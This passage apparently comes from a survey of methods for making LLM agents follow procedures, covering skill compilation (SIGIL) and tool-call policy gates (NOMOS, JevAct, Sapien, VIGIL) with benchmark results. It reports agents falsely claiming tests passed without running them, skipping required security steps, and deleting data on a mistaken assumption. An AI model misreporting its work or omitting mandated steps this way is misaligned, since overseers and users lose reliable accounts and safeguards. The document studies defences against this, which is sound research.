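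Other projects train the agent's own model to choose a skill. *SkillGate* (2026) gives the model 16 skills per task, including one written for the task and five designed to look relevant but mislead, and adds a separate training signal for the choice. *Skill1* (2026) also rewards selection separately, according to how well the model's ranking of the candidates matches their past success. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) rewards only a correct final answer, on the argument that a model trained to find one designated skill may overlook others that would also work. That leaves the model free to find a better skill, but it also rewards a model that ignores every skill and gets the answer right, so it would be a poor way to teach an agent a required procedure.

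A trained selector can also work alongside an unchanged model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one on Skill-Use in *The Router Within*. When someone installs a skill, the system runs its text through the agent's model once and stores a compressed record of the model's internal state. During a task, the system compares the current internal state with those records to make a shortlist, and the model then assesses each candidate in full. Only the comparison step requires training, and it has 7.9 million parameters, compared with the model's 32 billion. Qwen3-32B opened the right skill on 1.1% of tasks by itself and on 90.9% with the selector.

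The paper ranks this result above frontier models in Codex, but it lists only four of them. GPT-5.5 reached 96.6% in Han and colleagues' own results. A conventional search system reached 89.7%, although it loads a skill for every task, needed or not. Missed triggers therefore look fairly easy to fix, at least with a library of 79 skills. These figures don't show whether Qwen followed the skills it opened.

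Training a model to carry out procedures may be harder to separate from making it better in general. *Skill2Env* (2026) turned skills into practice environments and fine-tuned a model on work done in them. The model's SkillsBench score rose by 14.3 points with skills on and by 10.4 points when the harness didn't load them automatically, though the agent could still find the files. Most of the gain may therefore come from general competence, such as recovering from errors. SkillsBench can't show whether the model also skips fewer of a skill's steps, but testing the model on Skill-Use before and after the training would.

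## SIGIL and turning a written skill into a program

A model trained to follow skills more closely can still skip a step. Another approach is to translate the skill once into a program that runs the steps in order and calls the model only when a step needs judgment. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed this in July and called it skill compilation, after the compilers that translate code into instructions a computer can run. In their latest tests, the compiled programs carried out nearly all of the required steps, while agents with written skills carried out about half at best.

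One of the skills studied, `verification-before-completion`, forbids an agent from reporting that work is finished until it has run the relevant check and read the output. Agents routinely wrote that all tests had passed when they had not run any. They could restate the rule correctly, so clearer wording would probably not have helped. In the compiled version, ordinary code runs the check and records the exit code and the number of failures, and the model cannot fill in those fields. Adherence to this skill rose from 30% to 84%.

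### Code, questions and subtasks

A compiled skill contains three kinds of operation:

- Code handles any step whose result follows from its inputs, such as running a test or saving a file.
- A question to the model handles a single judgment, such as which of four categories a request belongs to. The program fixes the form of the answer in advance.
- A bounded subtask goes to an agent with a limited set of tools. An example is searching a large project until it finds the relevant module.

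The division resembles Tan's distinction between judgment and fixed computation, applied to every step of a skill. A model could perform almost any step, so the compiler's test is whether the inputs determine the result. If they do, the step runs as code.

Subtasks exist because some work can't follow a fixed list of calls. An agent looking for a fault has to decide where to look next based on what it has just found, and a program that set the searches in advance would prevent that.

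If a skill forbids an action, the compiler generates no step that performs it. This protection is weaker inside a subtask, because an agent with a shell can run commands that aren't in the program.

### Sending health data to an outside company

One of the paper's examples is a skill for HIPAA, the US law that protects the privacy of medical records. The law covers protected health information, or PHI, which is roughly any health information that someone could link to a particular person. Before a clinic lets an outside company handle PHI on its behalf, the two must sign a business associate agreement. The US health department's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* includes a duty to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible.

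Tessl's *HIPAA Compliance*, a public skill on the same subject, tells the agent to settle whether the data is PHI and whether the company needs an agreement before touching it. In one of its sample requests, a user asks whether patient messages can go into the company's analytics service. An agent that reads the skill might skip either question. A program compiled from such a skill works roughly like this (the code is invented and simplified):

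```
has_phi = ask_model("Does this text contain PHI?", text, answer=bool)

if has_phi and not agreement_confirmed(company):
    stop("Blocked: no confirmed agreement with " + company)

send(text, company)
```

Suppose the text is "Mrs Okafor's scan on 3 May showed no change" and the analytics company hasn't signed an agreement. The model answers yes to the question about PHI. The program then checks for an agreement, finds none and stops. Because the program controls whether the message is sent, a user can't get it sent by telling the model that the matter is urgent.

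The program is only as reliable as the two facts it uses. If `agreement_confirmed` comes from the clinic's register of contracts, it will rarely be wrong. If it comes from the user, the check will pass whenever a user confirms an agreement by mistake or in a hurry.

### From the text to the program

A model first reads the skill and proposes a list of requirements, each with an exact quotation. Code discards any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear in the skill, so the model can't add a rule without a source. Three more searches look for requirements the model missed. Another check compares the strength of each requirement with the quoted wording, since turning "may" into "must" changes the procedure. The compiler then freezes the list.

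Next it builds a typed graph. Each node is a step, labelled with who performs it and linked to the sentence that requires it, and the edges set the order of the steps. The graph is "typed" because it specifies what kind of value each step produces, so a step that answers a yes-or-no question can't return a paragraph.

Automatic checks then look for faults in the graph, such as a required document that no step writes, or a decision that a person should make but the graph gives to the model. They also reject a mandatory step that has been folded into a larger request to the model, because the model could skip it as easily as before. Another check rejects a step that only refers to a different file. The public HIPAA skill could fail this check because it is deliberately short and leaves the concrete rules to another skill, `healthcare-phi-compliance`. The compiler makes a limited number of repairs,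 and if faults remain, it reports them and produces no program.

Finally, fixed rules turn the graph into code without using a model, so the same graph always gives the same program. A reviewer can therefore check the graph instead of the code. But two compilations of the same skill can produce different graphs, because a model helps build them.

### Results on two sets of skills

Dantanarayana and colleagues published a larger test in July and a different one in a revised version in September:

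| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks | 90 | 33 |
| Runs of each task | 3 | 3 |
| Models running the skills | 2 | 4 |
| Mean adherence, written skill | 56% and 68% | 26.2% to 54.0% |
| Mean adherence, compiled skill | 86% and 86% | 96.4% to 100% |

The compiled skills did far better in both tests. The rise from 86% to nearly 100% may come from a better compiler, skills better suited to compilation, or both, so the September figures are not a reliable guide to how an arbitrary skill would perform.

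In July, the models were GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the written skills more closely, but it made no difference to the compiled skills because the program already fixed most of the steps. Compilation therefore helps most with cheap, weak models.

With GPT-4o, the compiled programs completed the whole procedure in 65% of runs, compared with 28% for the written skills. Their average was 86%, so the other 35% of runs must have averaged about 60%, which means the failures were concentrated in a minority of runs. One possible reason is that a program that lacks a step skips it in every run.

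In September, the compiled skills used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than the written ones with three of the models, but 2.13 times as many with a Llama model. The July results suggest an explanation. Compiled skills used more tokens when they ran a long investigation that the agent with the written skill had cut short or skipped, and on one such skill they used 7.64 times as many. If the Llama model often stopped early with the written skills, that would partly explain why it used fewer tokens with them. The token counts also exclude the tokens used for compiling.

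### Success on SkillsBench

The September version also reports gains on SkillsBench, which grades only the final output. In a separate study on the same benchmark, *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compiling from text alone was less successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned a skill and one request into a set of programs and instructions before anyone had attempted the task. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed visibly and the agent had to recover. On 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error. Scores rose on 10 tasks and fell on 12, and the typical task used 1.24 times as many tokens, including compilation.

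Ni and colleagues didn't test SIGIL, and their compiler lacked SIGIL's checks on the requirements. But any compiler that works only from the skill's text could fail for the same reason. A skill for analysing spreadsheets doesn't specify the column names in a particular spreadsheet, so the compiler has to guess them.

Their solution was to let the agent do the task once with the written skill, compile the record of that run into programs, and replay the programs before accepting them. Repeating the same request then took 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Opus 4.8, with about the same scores. The savings held when they changed the requests slightly. Because this method copies what worked in one run, it offers less assurance than SIGIL that the program includes every requirement in the skill.

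### Why better wording isn't enough

Dantanarayana and colleagues also tested two methods that keep the skill as text. GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt based on earlier runs, reached 37.2% adherence. *SkVM* (2026), which adapts a skill to a particular model and harness, reached 31.7%. Both figures are within the range of the original skills on the four models. The July results by skill also suggest that the gain comes from moving steps into code. The gain was largest for skills made up mostly of fixed tool calls and smallest for those that mainly involve writing. With GPT-5, the written version did better on four of the 30 skills, mostly ones that depend on judgment.

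In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a similar compiler and tested it on 488 cases from 11 professional procedures. Across three models, agents resolved an average of 56% of the cases with the original text, 63% with text rewritten by a model, 73% with code a model had written directly from the text, and 84% with the compiler. The compiler did 16 points worse without its checks for a faithful translation, so the gain comes partly from using a program and partly from checking that it matches the text.

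In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the effects of information and enforcement separately. Qwen3-235B managed ten-step projects in which the user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan midway. It made no mistakes in 38% of projects when it had only the conversation, and in 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. Adding an explicit instruction at each turn, such as a note that a step was already done, raised this to 84%, and having software also refuse steps that weren't allowed raised it to 98%. When the model could reason before each turn, the lowest score rose to 80% and the highest was 95%, so a stronger model may gain much less from enforcement.

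### What an adherence of 100% means

GPT-5 judged whether each run met a list of requirements that experts had reviewed. The review makes the list more trustworthy, but GPT-5 can still misread a run. It may also favour compiled programs, which log each step that code performed. In July, the researchers rescored the runs without giving automatic credit for these steps. The compiled skills' score fell from 86% to 77%, still well above the written skills' 56%.

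Adherence leaves out requirements that don't apply. In the July scoring, these include any requirement that matters only at a point the run never reaches. This is fair when a program correctly takes a different branch, but it can hide a wrong judgment. If the model fails to recognise PHI in a message, the program sends the message without checking for an agreement. The judge can then mark the agreement check as not applicable and give the run 100%, even though sending the message broke the law that the skill is about.

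Models recognise PHI well but not perfectly. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of the identifying details in notes on children with cancer, but it also raised 2,264 false alarms. Asking the same model to check its work can make the results worse. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model that reviewed its own findings discarded a quarter of the real PHI.

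These figures count individual details, such as a name or a date, while the program relies on one judgment about a whole text. A long medical note contains many such details, so missing one rarely changes the answer, but a short message may contain only one. Suppose a clinic wants to send 10,000 short messages to a company it has no agreement with, 2,000 of them contain PHI, and the model recognises 98% of those. Even though it runs every step, the program will block 1,960 messages and send 40 that it should have blocked.

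A developer can avoid this by checking for an agreement before asking about PHI, and blocking every message to a company without one. The public skill's text supports this stricter design because it treats outside services as blocked until their status is clear. The clinic would also have to hold back harmless messages to those companies.

In the September test, the compiler built 83.7% of the requirements into the structure of the programs. The rest, about one in six, still depended on the model, so even a perfect score on all 99 runs with a given model doesn't guarantee that the programs will meet them in a later run.

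### Mistranslated requirements

An exact quotation proves that a sentence is in the skill, but not that the program implements it correctly. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a procedure for assigning patients to care programmes allows referrals only from certain sources, but the first compiled version checked that a referral existed and not who had made it. The hook in the library experiment had a similar fault, because it accepted a status check on any book.

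Xu and colleagues' compiler caught this error with a dry run. It generated a case in which an unqualified person referred a patient for a good reason, then ran a model on the case twice, once with the original text and once with the compiled version. The results differed, which located the fault. A dry run of the HIPAA program could use a company that has signed an agreement for a different service. Such tests will miss an error if the model misreads the original text the same way the compiler did.

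A mistranslated skill repeats the same error every time the program runs, so running it again doesn't reveal the problem. On warehouse inspections, Xu and colleagues' compiled procedure scored 50% with each of three models, while Qwen3-235B scored 80% with the original text. The identical scores suggest that the program contained a wrong rule that Qwen3-235B avoided when it worked from the text. Dantanarayana and colleagues compiled each skill only once for their evaluation, so their three runs per task tested the same translation three times. To find out how often the compiler mistranslates a skill, they would have to compile each one repeatedly.

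### Edits and unexpected requests

After someone edits a written skill, the next agent to open it reads the new version, but a compiled program keeps following the old one until someone recompiles it. If the clinic adds a rule that its privacy officer must approve each new company, the program will keep sending data without approval. A simple safeguard would be to store a fingerprint of the skill's text in the program and block it from running if the text has changed. Ni and colleagues note that a compiled skill can also go out of date when its environment changes, which a fingerprint of the text wouldn't detect.

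Xu and colleagues' compiler took under five minutes for a typical procedure and cost less than three dollars on average, so recompiling after an edit is fast and cheap. Checking the new program takes more effort, because recompiling may also change parts that the edit didn't concern. The links from each step to its sentence help a reviewer find these changes, and tests like Tan's can rerun old cases automatically.

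A program can also follow only the paths its compiler included. The hand-built graph in the library experiment failed almost every time a user asked which books they had. The HIPAA program could fail similarly if it required a business associate agreement from every outside recipient. The law doesn't require one when a clinic sends records to another doctor for treatment, so the program would hold up urgent referrals.

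Ni and colleagues keep the written skill available for such cases. If a compiled step fails, the software hands that step back to the model with the error message, and the remaining steps stay compiled. This happened in 11 of 481 runs. The handoff works only when the step fails visibly. Three of their programs had copied a value from the original request and returned wrong answers without an error when the request changed.

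### Forbidding a step and ensuring one

The public HIPAA skill forbids sending PHI to a company without an agreement. It also requires a record each time someone reads or changes PHI. A check before each tool call can enforce the prohibition, because the agent has to make a call to break it. But the check has no call to block if the agent never writes the record.

A check can enforce some required steps indirectly, by refusing a later action until the agent has done them. For example, it can block `send` until the record exists. This doesn't work for a final step unless the check can also stop the agent from finishing. The confirmation hook in the library experiment did this by sending the agent back to work. But the hook couldn't send the email itself, and an agent that crashes or runs out of time never reaches the hook.

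Missing steps can be more common than forbidden actions. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined coding runs that had passed their functional tests. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of the runs omitted a necessary security step, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. These figures are approximate because a model assigned the labels. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash added a "Remember me" option to a backup program but no server check to reject expired sessions, so an old login would continue to work. Missing steps are also hard to spot afterwards. When Feng and colleagues gave 14 models complete records of other runs, the best model found only 49% of the missing steps.

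The enforcement software in Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiment had the same limit. It reliably blocked forbidden steps, but the agent still left out 68 steps that it should have performed. The software caused 35 of these omissions by misreading the plan and blocking an allowed step. In another 17 cases, the agent declined to perform a step even though the software had told it to proceed.

Checking a whole plan before the agent acts can reveal a missing step. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan as a graph, and a program verifier tests whether every path satisfies the rules, including rules about later steps. If a plan for cancelling a flight never checks whether the passenger has already flown, the verifier rejects it. By default, however, the agent may depart from the plan, so a correct plan doesn't ensure that the agent will carry out its last step.

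SIGIL goes further by having the program perform the step. In the health-data example, a line of code would write the record whenever the program reached it. That line could still fail, for instance if the logging service were down. If it came after `send`, the data would already have left the clinic without a record, so the program should write the record first and send the data only if that succeeds.

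## Checking each tool call against written policy

A compiled program suits a job whose steps can be listed in advance. But an airline customer may want to change a flight, ask about baggage and then cancel a different trip, so the agent has to choose its own calls. The airline can still check each call against its written policy before the call runs. This check can allow a flight change for one reservation and block it for another, whereas a narrow credential blocks a whole kind of operation.

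Liguori wrote the library agent's steering hooks by hand. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from the policy document, and ordinary code checks the drafts and enforces those that pass. On an airline benchmark, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the rules also blocked some changes that the policy allows.

### A blocked flight change, step by step

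The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS turns it into a rule that in essence looks like this:

```
type:       forbidden
tool:       update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

Suppose a customer asks to move a flight from 3 May to 5 May. (The booking is invented.) The agent looks up the reservation, and the result gives the cabin as basic economy. The gate copies this into its own record of facts. The agent describes the change, the customer says yes, and the agent proposes the call:

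```
{"name": "update_reservation_flights",
 "input": {"reservation_id": "K4T9QZ", "flights": ["5 May"]}}
```

Before the call runs, the gate checks the rules for this tool. One requires the customer's confirmation, which is on record. Another is the basic-economy rule, so the gate looks up the fare class it recorded for K4T9QZ, finds basic economy and blocks the call. The agent receives an error with the rule's identifier and the policy sentence, so it can explain the refusal to the customer. The gate uses no language model, and a decision takes about three microseconds.

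A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition is true, whereas a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. The difference matters when a fact is missing. If no confirmation is on record, the confirmation precondition blocks the call. But if the agent never looked up the reservation, no fare class is on record, and the forbidden rule about basic economy lets the call through. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about consent and authorisation.

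A further precondition requiring the agent to look up a reservation before changing it would close this gap, but the compiler didn't produce one for the airline. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, only two violations got past the gate, and in both the agent changed a reservation without looking it up first.

### Why the agent's own statements don't count

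The gate accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's messages. A customer's "yes" can establish consent, and the reservation system can establish the fare class. If the agent writes that the customer has agreed or that the ticket is in economy, the gate ignores that claim.

An agent that has misunderstood a situation will usually describe it wrongly. The PocketOS agent assumed that a volume belonged only to staging. A gate that relied on the agent's description would have approved the deletion because of the same mistake that led to it. A gate that ignores the agent's statements is also more reliable when manipulated text has misled the agent.

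Each confirmation covers only one attempt. The gate clears it after letting a change through, even if the change then fails. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent that retries on its own can drift from what the customer approved.

### From a policy document to ten rules

NOMOS first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, but it can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. People write the list and the code that tests each condition. The list has 34 conditions in total for the airline, retail and telecom policies. It removed an error found in an earlier version, where the model could phrase rules freely and wrote some of them backwards, blocking the case that the policy allowed.

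The model goes through the policy five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in most of the runs. For the airline, this produced 79 candidate rules, of which 42 were duplicates and 10 went into the gate.

Ordinary code also checks for rules that could never work. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The code removed those two tools from the rule. It also corrected an airline rule that required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status, and rejected rules that read an argument the tool doesn't have.

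Such defects affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. To see what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues compiled new candidates with all the checks turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. To catch such mistakes, NOMOS replays old conversations and counts how often the new rules would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags any rule that blocks at least 90% of such calls to a tool.

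### Violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the agent receives a written policy, read-only tools, and tools that change data. In some tasks the agent must make a correct change, and in others it must refuse a request that the policy forbids. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

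The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, which also compiled the rules. The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that went through | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
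| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed on every attempt | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Runs that passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so that they would not grade the gate by its own rules. The violation rates count only violations of these 27 rules.

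The gate clearly reduced violations in both domains. In retail, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate contained a violation that the benchmark's scoring did not detect, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The gate's effect on success is less certain. The airline gain of 8.4 points for a single run could be due to chance, although the gains for two, three and four successes in a row are statistically significant. In retail, none of the changes in success was significant.

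The airline agent also made far fewer changes, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. The effect was more extreme with Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of successful runs rose from 22.8% to 46.8% but only 28 data-changing calls went through in 250 runs. So at least 89 of the 117 successful runs changed no data. Much of the improvement on this benchmark evidently comes from tasks where the right response is to refuse, so an airline whose customers mostly make permitted requests would benefit less.

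Yu and colleagues also built their own version of *PolicyGuard* (2026), in which a language model reads the conversation and checks each data-changing call against a checklist. This version did about as well as the gate, but the average conversation took 37 seconds instead of 21. When a small local model did the checking, the share of tasks the agent passed on all five attempts fell to 16%, half the gate's figure.

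NOMOS itself is proprietary, so other researchers can read its rules but can't rerun the system.

### Permitted changes that the gate blocked

The basic-economy rule in the worked example is partly wrong. The airline's policy lets customers change cabin even on a basic-economy ticket, but the agent uses the same tool for cabin changes as for flight changes, so the rule also blocks customers who want to keep their flights and pay for a better seat. In a sample of blocked calls from otherwise successful runs, this rule had blocked 15 calls, all of them cabin changes. The policy permitted at least four of them. A model that reviewed the other 11 objected to them for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as how the agent had presented the price.

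The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the gate with them couldn't reveal it. In the runs without a gate, the rules would also have blocked all 228 airline calls that the gate would have blocked. Replaying old conversations didn't reveal the mistake either, because the gate would have blocked 31 of the 43 calls to this tool in successful runs (72%), which is below the 90% threshold. A better rule would check whether the call changes the flights or only the cabin.

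The mistake also rules out a solution that the policy allows. Zhang and colleagues put a similar gate on the same airline tasks. In one task, the correct solution is to upgrade a basic-economy reservation and then change its flights. Their agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate rightly blocked it. An agent can recover by upgrading first, but NOMOS's rule would block the upgrade too.

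Repeated requests for confirmation caused most of the other disputed refusals. The reviewing model examined 109 blocked calls from successful runs and classified 57 as permitted. In 48 of these, the customer had said yes once, but the gate required another yes for a further change.

Limiting where facts can come from causes some refusals. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, Yu and colleagues let the agent act only on people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the article's address appears only in the colleague's message, so the gate blocks the agent from opening it. Success on ordinary tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. On travel tasks, where users usually name the hotel they want, it fell only from 75% to 70%. Before adopting such a rule, a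 company should check how its agent normally finds the people and pages it acts on.

### Clauses that depend on the conversation

*PolicyGuard* divides the airline policy's requirements into those about a call's arguments and those about the process, such as what the agent looked up or what the customer said. NOMOS can handle a simple "yes" from the customer, but some clauses need more interpretation. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if the customer's insurance covers the reason for it. The reservation record doesn't contain that reason.

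*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a "decision gate" called JevAct for such clauses. Code checks what can be determined from the records, such as whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling. A fixed rule then combines the results. It allows a cancellation only if, among other things, the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip, at least one of the policy's grounds for cancelling applies, and the customer asked for the cancellation and confirmed it.

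The model gives each answer as a probability, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. An uncertain answer therefore lets the call through.

JevAct is stricter when an agent tries to hand a customer to a human. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the agent guides customers through repairs on their own phones, it often does this too early. JevAct compares the conversation with a checklist of troubleshooting steps and sends the agent back if a required step is still open. The compiler's first checklist counted the step "enable roaming" as settled if the customer wasn't travelling, so the step looked settled even when nobody had mentioned travel. The compiler's instructions now state that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, so the checklist includes asking the customer about travel.

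All eight models tested on the telecom tasks passed a larger share of them in all three attempts. That share rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend on how the customer behaves. On the airline tasks, four of six models improved on the same measure and two got worse. JevAct can't guarantee that every rule holds, because it limits how often it sends a proposal back so that the agent can't get stuck in a loop.

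In a test with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the code checks seem to have accounted for most of the improvement. Success rose from 50% to 68% with the code alone, to 57% with the questions alone and to 72% with both. Each version ran only once per task, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

### Rules about the order of calls

A company's policy can't catch every wrong call, because it doesn't describe what a particular customer wants. JevAct's developers examined 101 incorrect airline calls and found that 42 failed none of the compiled questions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new policy for each request before the agent starts work.

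Their policies describe the permitted sequences of calls, which Sapien tracks with a state machine, a program that records how far a process has got and what may come next. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the machine works roughly like this:

| Progress so far | Call allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing done | Read the list of invoices |
| Invoices read | Pay Acme the amount on its invoice |
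| Invoice paid | None |

The agent can't pay a different company, make up an amount or pay before it has read the invoices. It also can't pay twice, because the machine allows no call after the payment. If a request contains two separate jobs, the policy can let the agent alternate between them while keeping the steps of each job in order.

Sapien had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without it, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of much longer tasks, success rates with and without Sapien differed by at most four percentage points. Tiffany and colleagues also checked whether any permitted sequence of calls could lead to 212 harmful outcomes on Toolathlon, such as changing a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of them, twice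 as many as a simple list of permitted tools. Writing and checking a policy takes time, and the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, compared with 548 without it.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from the text of a skill. In one example, an agent finds moving objects in dashcam video. It first estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to mark the objects. The rules require the agent to validate an intermediate result like this before using it, but in a recorded run it validated only the finished file. Each call was fine by itself, and the missing check was visible only in the sequence of calls.

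For this case, VIGIL requires the agent to validate x before using that same x. The hook in the library experiment did not link validation to use in this way. VIGIL can also require that one step follow another, but it can check whether the agent obeyed such a rule only when the run ends.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of the other 80. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge on the same records, caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. Li and colleagues then ran agents with published skills 216 times and confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. In one case, a general skill for the data company Databricks included an instruction to stop if the agent's command-line tool was out of date. The skills for specific jobs didn't include it, and the agent went ahead without a successful version check. These tests used recorded runs or stand-ins for the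 real commands, so they don't show how well agents finish their work after VIGIL blocks a call.

### A rule that requires an action

Most of these rules stop a call, but a policy can also require an extra one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) gives the example of a car's voice assistant that, when it turns on the air conditioning, must also close every window more than 20% open.

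Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. Before anything runs, the check predicts the resulting state of the car and finds two windows above the limit. It sends the proposal back with the missing calls to close the driver's and passenger's windows, and passes it if the agent adds them. It also rejects a proposal that closes the rear windows, which the rule doesn't cover. The check can enforce this rule because turning on the air conditioning is a call that it can hold back.

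In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the full system passed 53.3% on all three attempts, compared with 50% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. The gap was wider for tasks passed at least once, at 80% compared with 66.7%. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that their checks don't help when no compiled rule covers a task. The system also used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19 seconds per turn instead of three, a long wait for a driver.

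### Unclear clauses and missing facts

The designs differ in what their rules can express and in what happens when a fact is missing.

| Design | Source of the rules | What a rule can express | If a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Company policy | A condition that forbids a call or must hold first | A precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through |
| JevAct | Company policy | Facts from records combined with judgments about the conversation | An uncertain answer lets a change through, but an undiscussed step stays open |
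| Sapien | The user's request | The order of calls and the values they share | The agent has to fetch the data first |
| VIGIL | A skill's text | Steps that must come before or after others, for the same item | A step that isn't in the record counts as not done |
| In-car assistant | Company policy | Further calls that an action requires | The agent has to look it up first |

Blocking a call whenever a fact is missing is the safest choice if a mistake is hard to undo. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a door lock, which stays shut if the reading that shows someone is home is missing or at least 30 seconds old. The same rule would be a nuisance in customer service, where the agent can get most missing facts by looking them up or asking. Making the agent fetch the fact seems better there, provided it has a tool for doing so.

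Unclear wording is harder to deal with. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes, but it isn't clear whether one yes can cover two changes. NOMOS requires a yes for each. If one yes is enough, the violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the gain in violation-free retail runs shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7. A human agent can settle this case by case, but compiling the policy fixes one reading, which the gate applies to every customer. The company should choose that reading itself before anyone compiles the policy.

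Compilers also mistranslate clear clauses. One skill's rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but VIGIL's compiler dropped the word "bulk", so the compiled rule flagged a user who moved a single appointment. The first version of JevAct's code sometimes treated an error message as a customer record. After the compiler reviewed a sample of the calls the code had flagged, false alarms fell from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.

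A clause that the compiler misses is harder to notice, because nothing gets blocked and nobody complains. NOMOS drew rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses the compiler had left out, one about where refunds go and the other about exchanging an item for itself.

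### What the agent does after a refusal

When NOMOS, JevAct and Sapien block a call, they also return the reason, so the agent doesn't have to guess what was wrong. NOMOS returns the policy clause, JevAct lists the failed questions, and Sapien returns the argument that failed and the code that checked it. The agent can then correct the call, ask the customer for something or explain why it can't help.

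How often an agent recovers from a refusal depends on whether it has another option. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The blocked call there was usually the one the task needed, such as changing a payment, so the agent could only repeat it or give up. Some of these policies were too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

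Sending a tool call back to an agent can help even without giving a reason. JevAct's developers tested a version that sent back every data-changing call once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1, the share of airline tasks passed in all three attempts rose only from 26% to 28%, while the real gate raised it to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b, both versions raised it from 32% to 42%, so for that model the chance to reconsider may have mattered more than the explanation.

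An accurate reason for blocking a call can also leave out what to do next. In one NOMOS run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent fixed the error and tried again, but the first attempt had used up the confirmation, so the gate blocked the second. The agent told the customer that a system restriction prevented the booking and transferred them to a human. It only needed to ask the customer to confirm again, and the error message could have included that instruction.

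### When the policy changes

Recompiling a policy is cheap. NOMOS compiled the airline's policy with 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model and incurred no fees with the local one. The in-car system stores its compiled rules under a fingerprint of the policy text, so any edit triggers a new compilation.

The work around the compiler takes longer. If the airline forbids changes within two hours of departure, the new rule needs a condition for the time left before the flight. If the fixed list has no such condition, an engineer has to add it and write the code that tests it. Someone also has to check the new rules, which NOMOS makes easier by keeping the original sentence with each rule and reporting every candidate it rejected or repaired.

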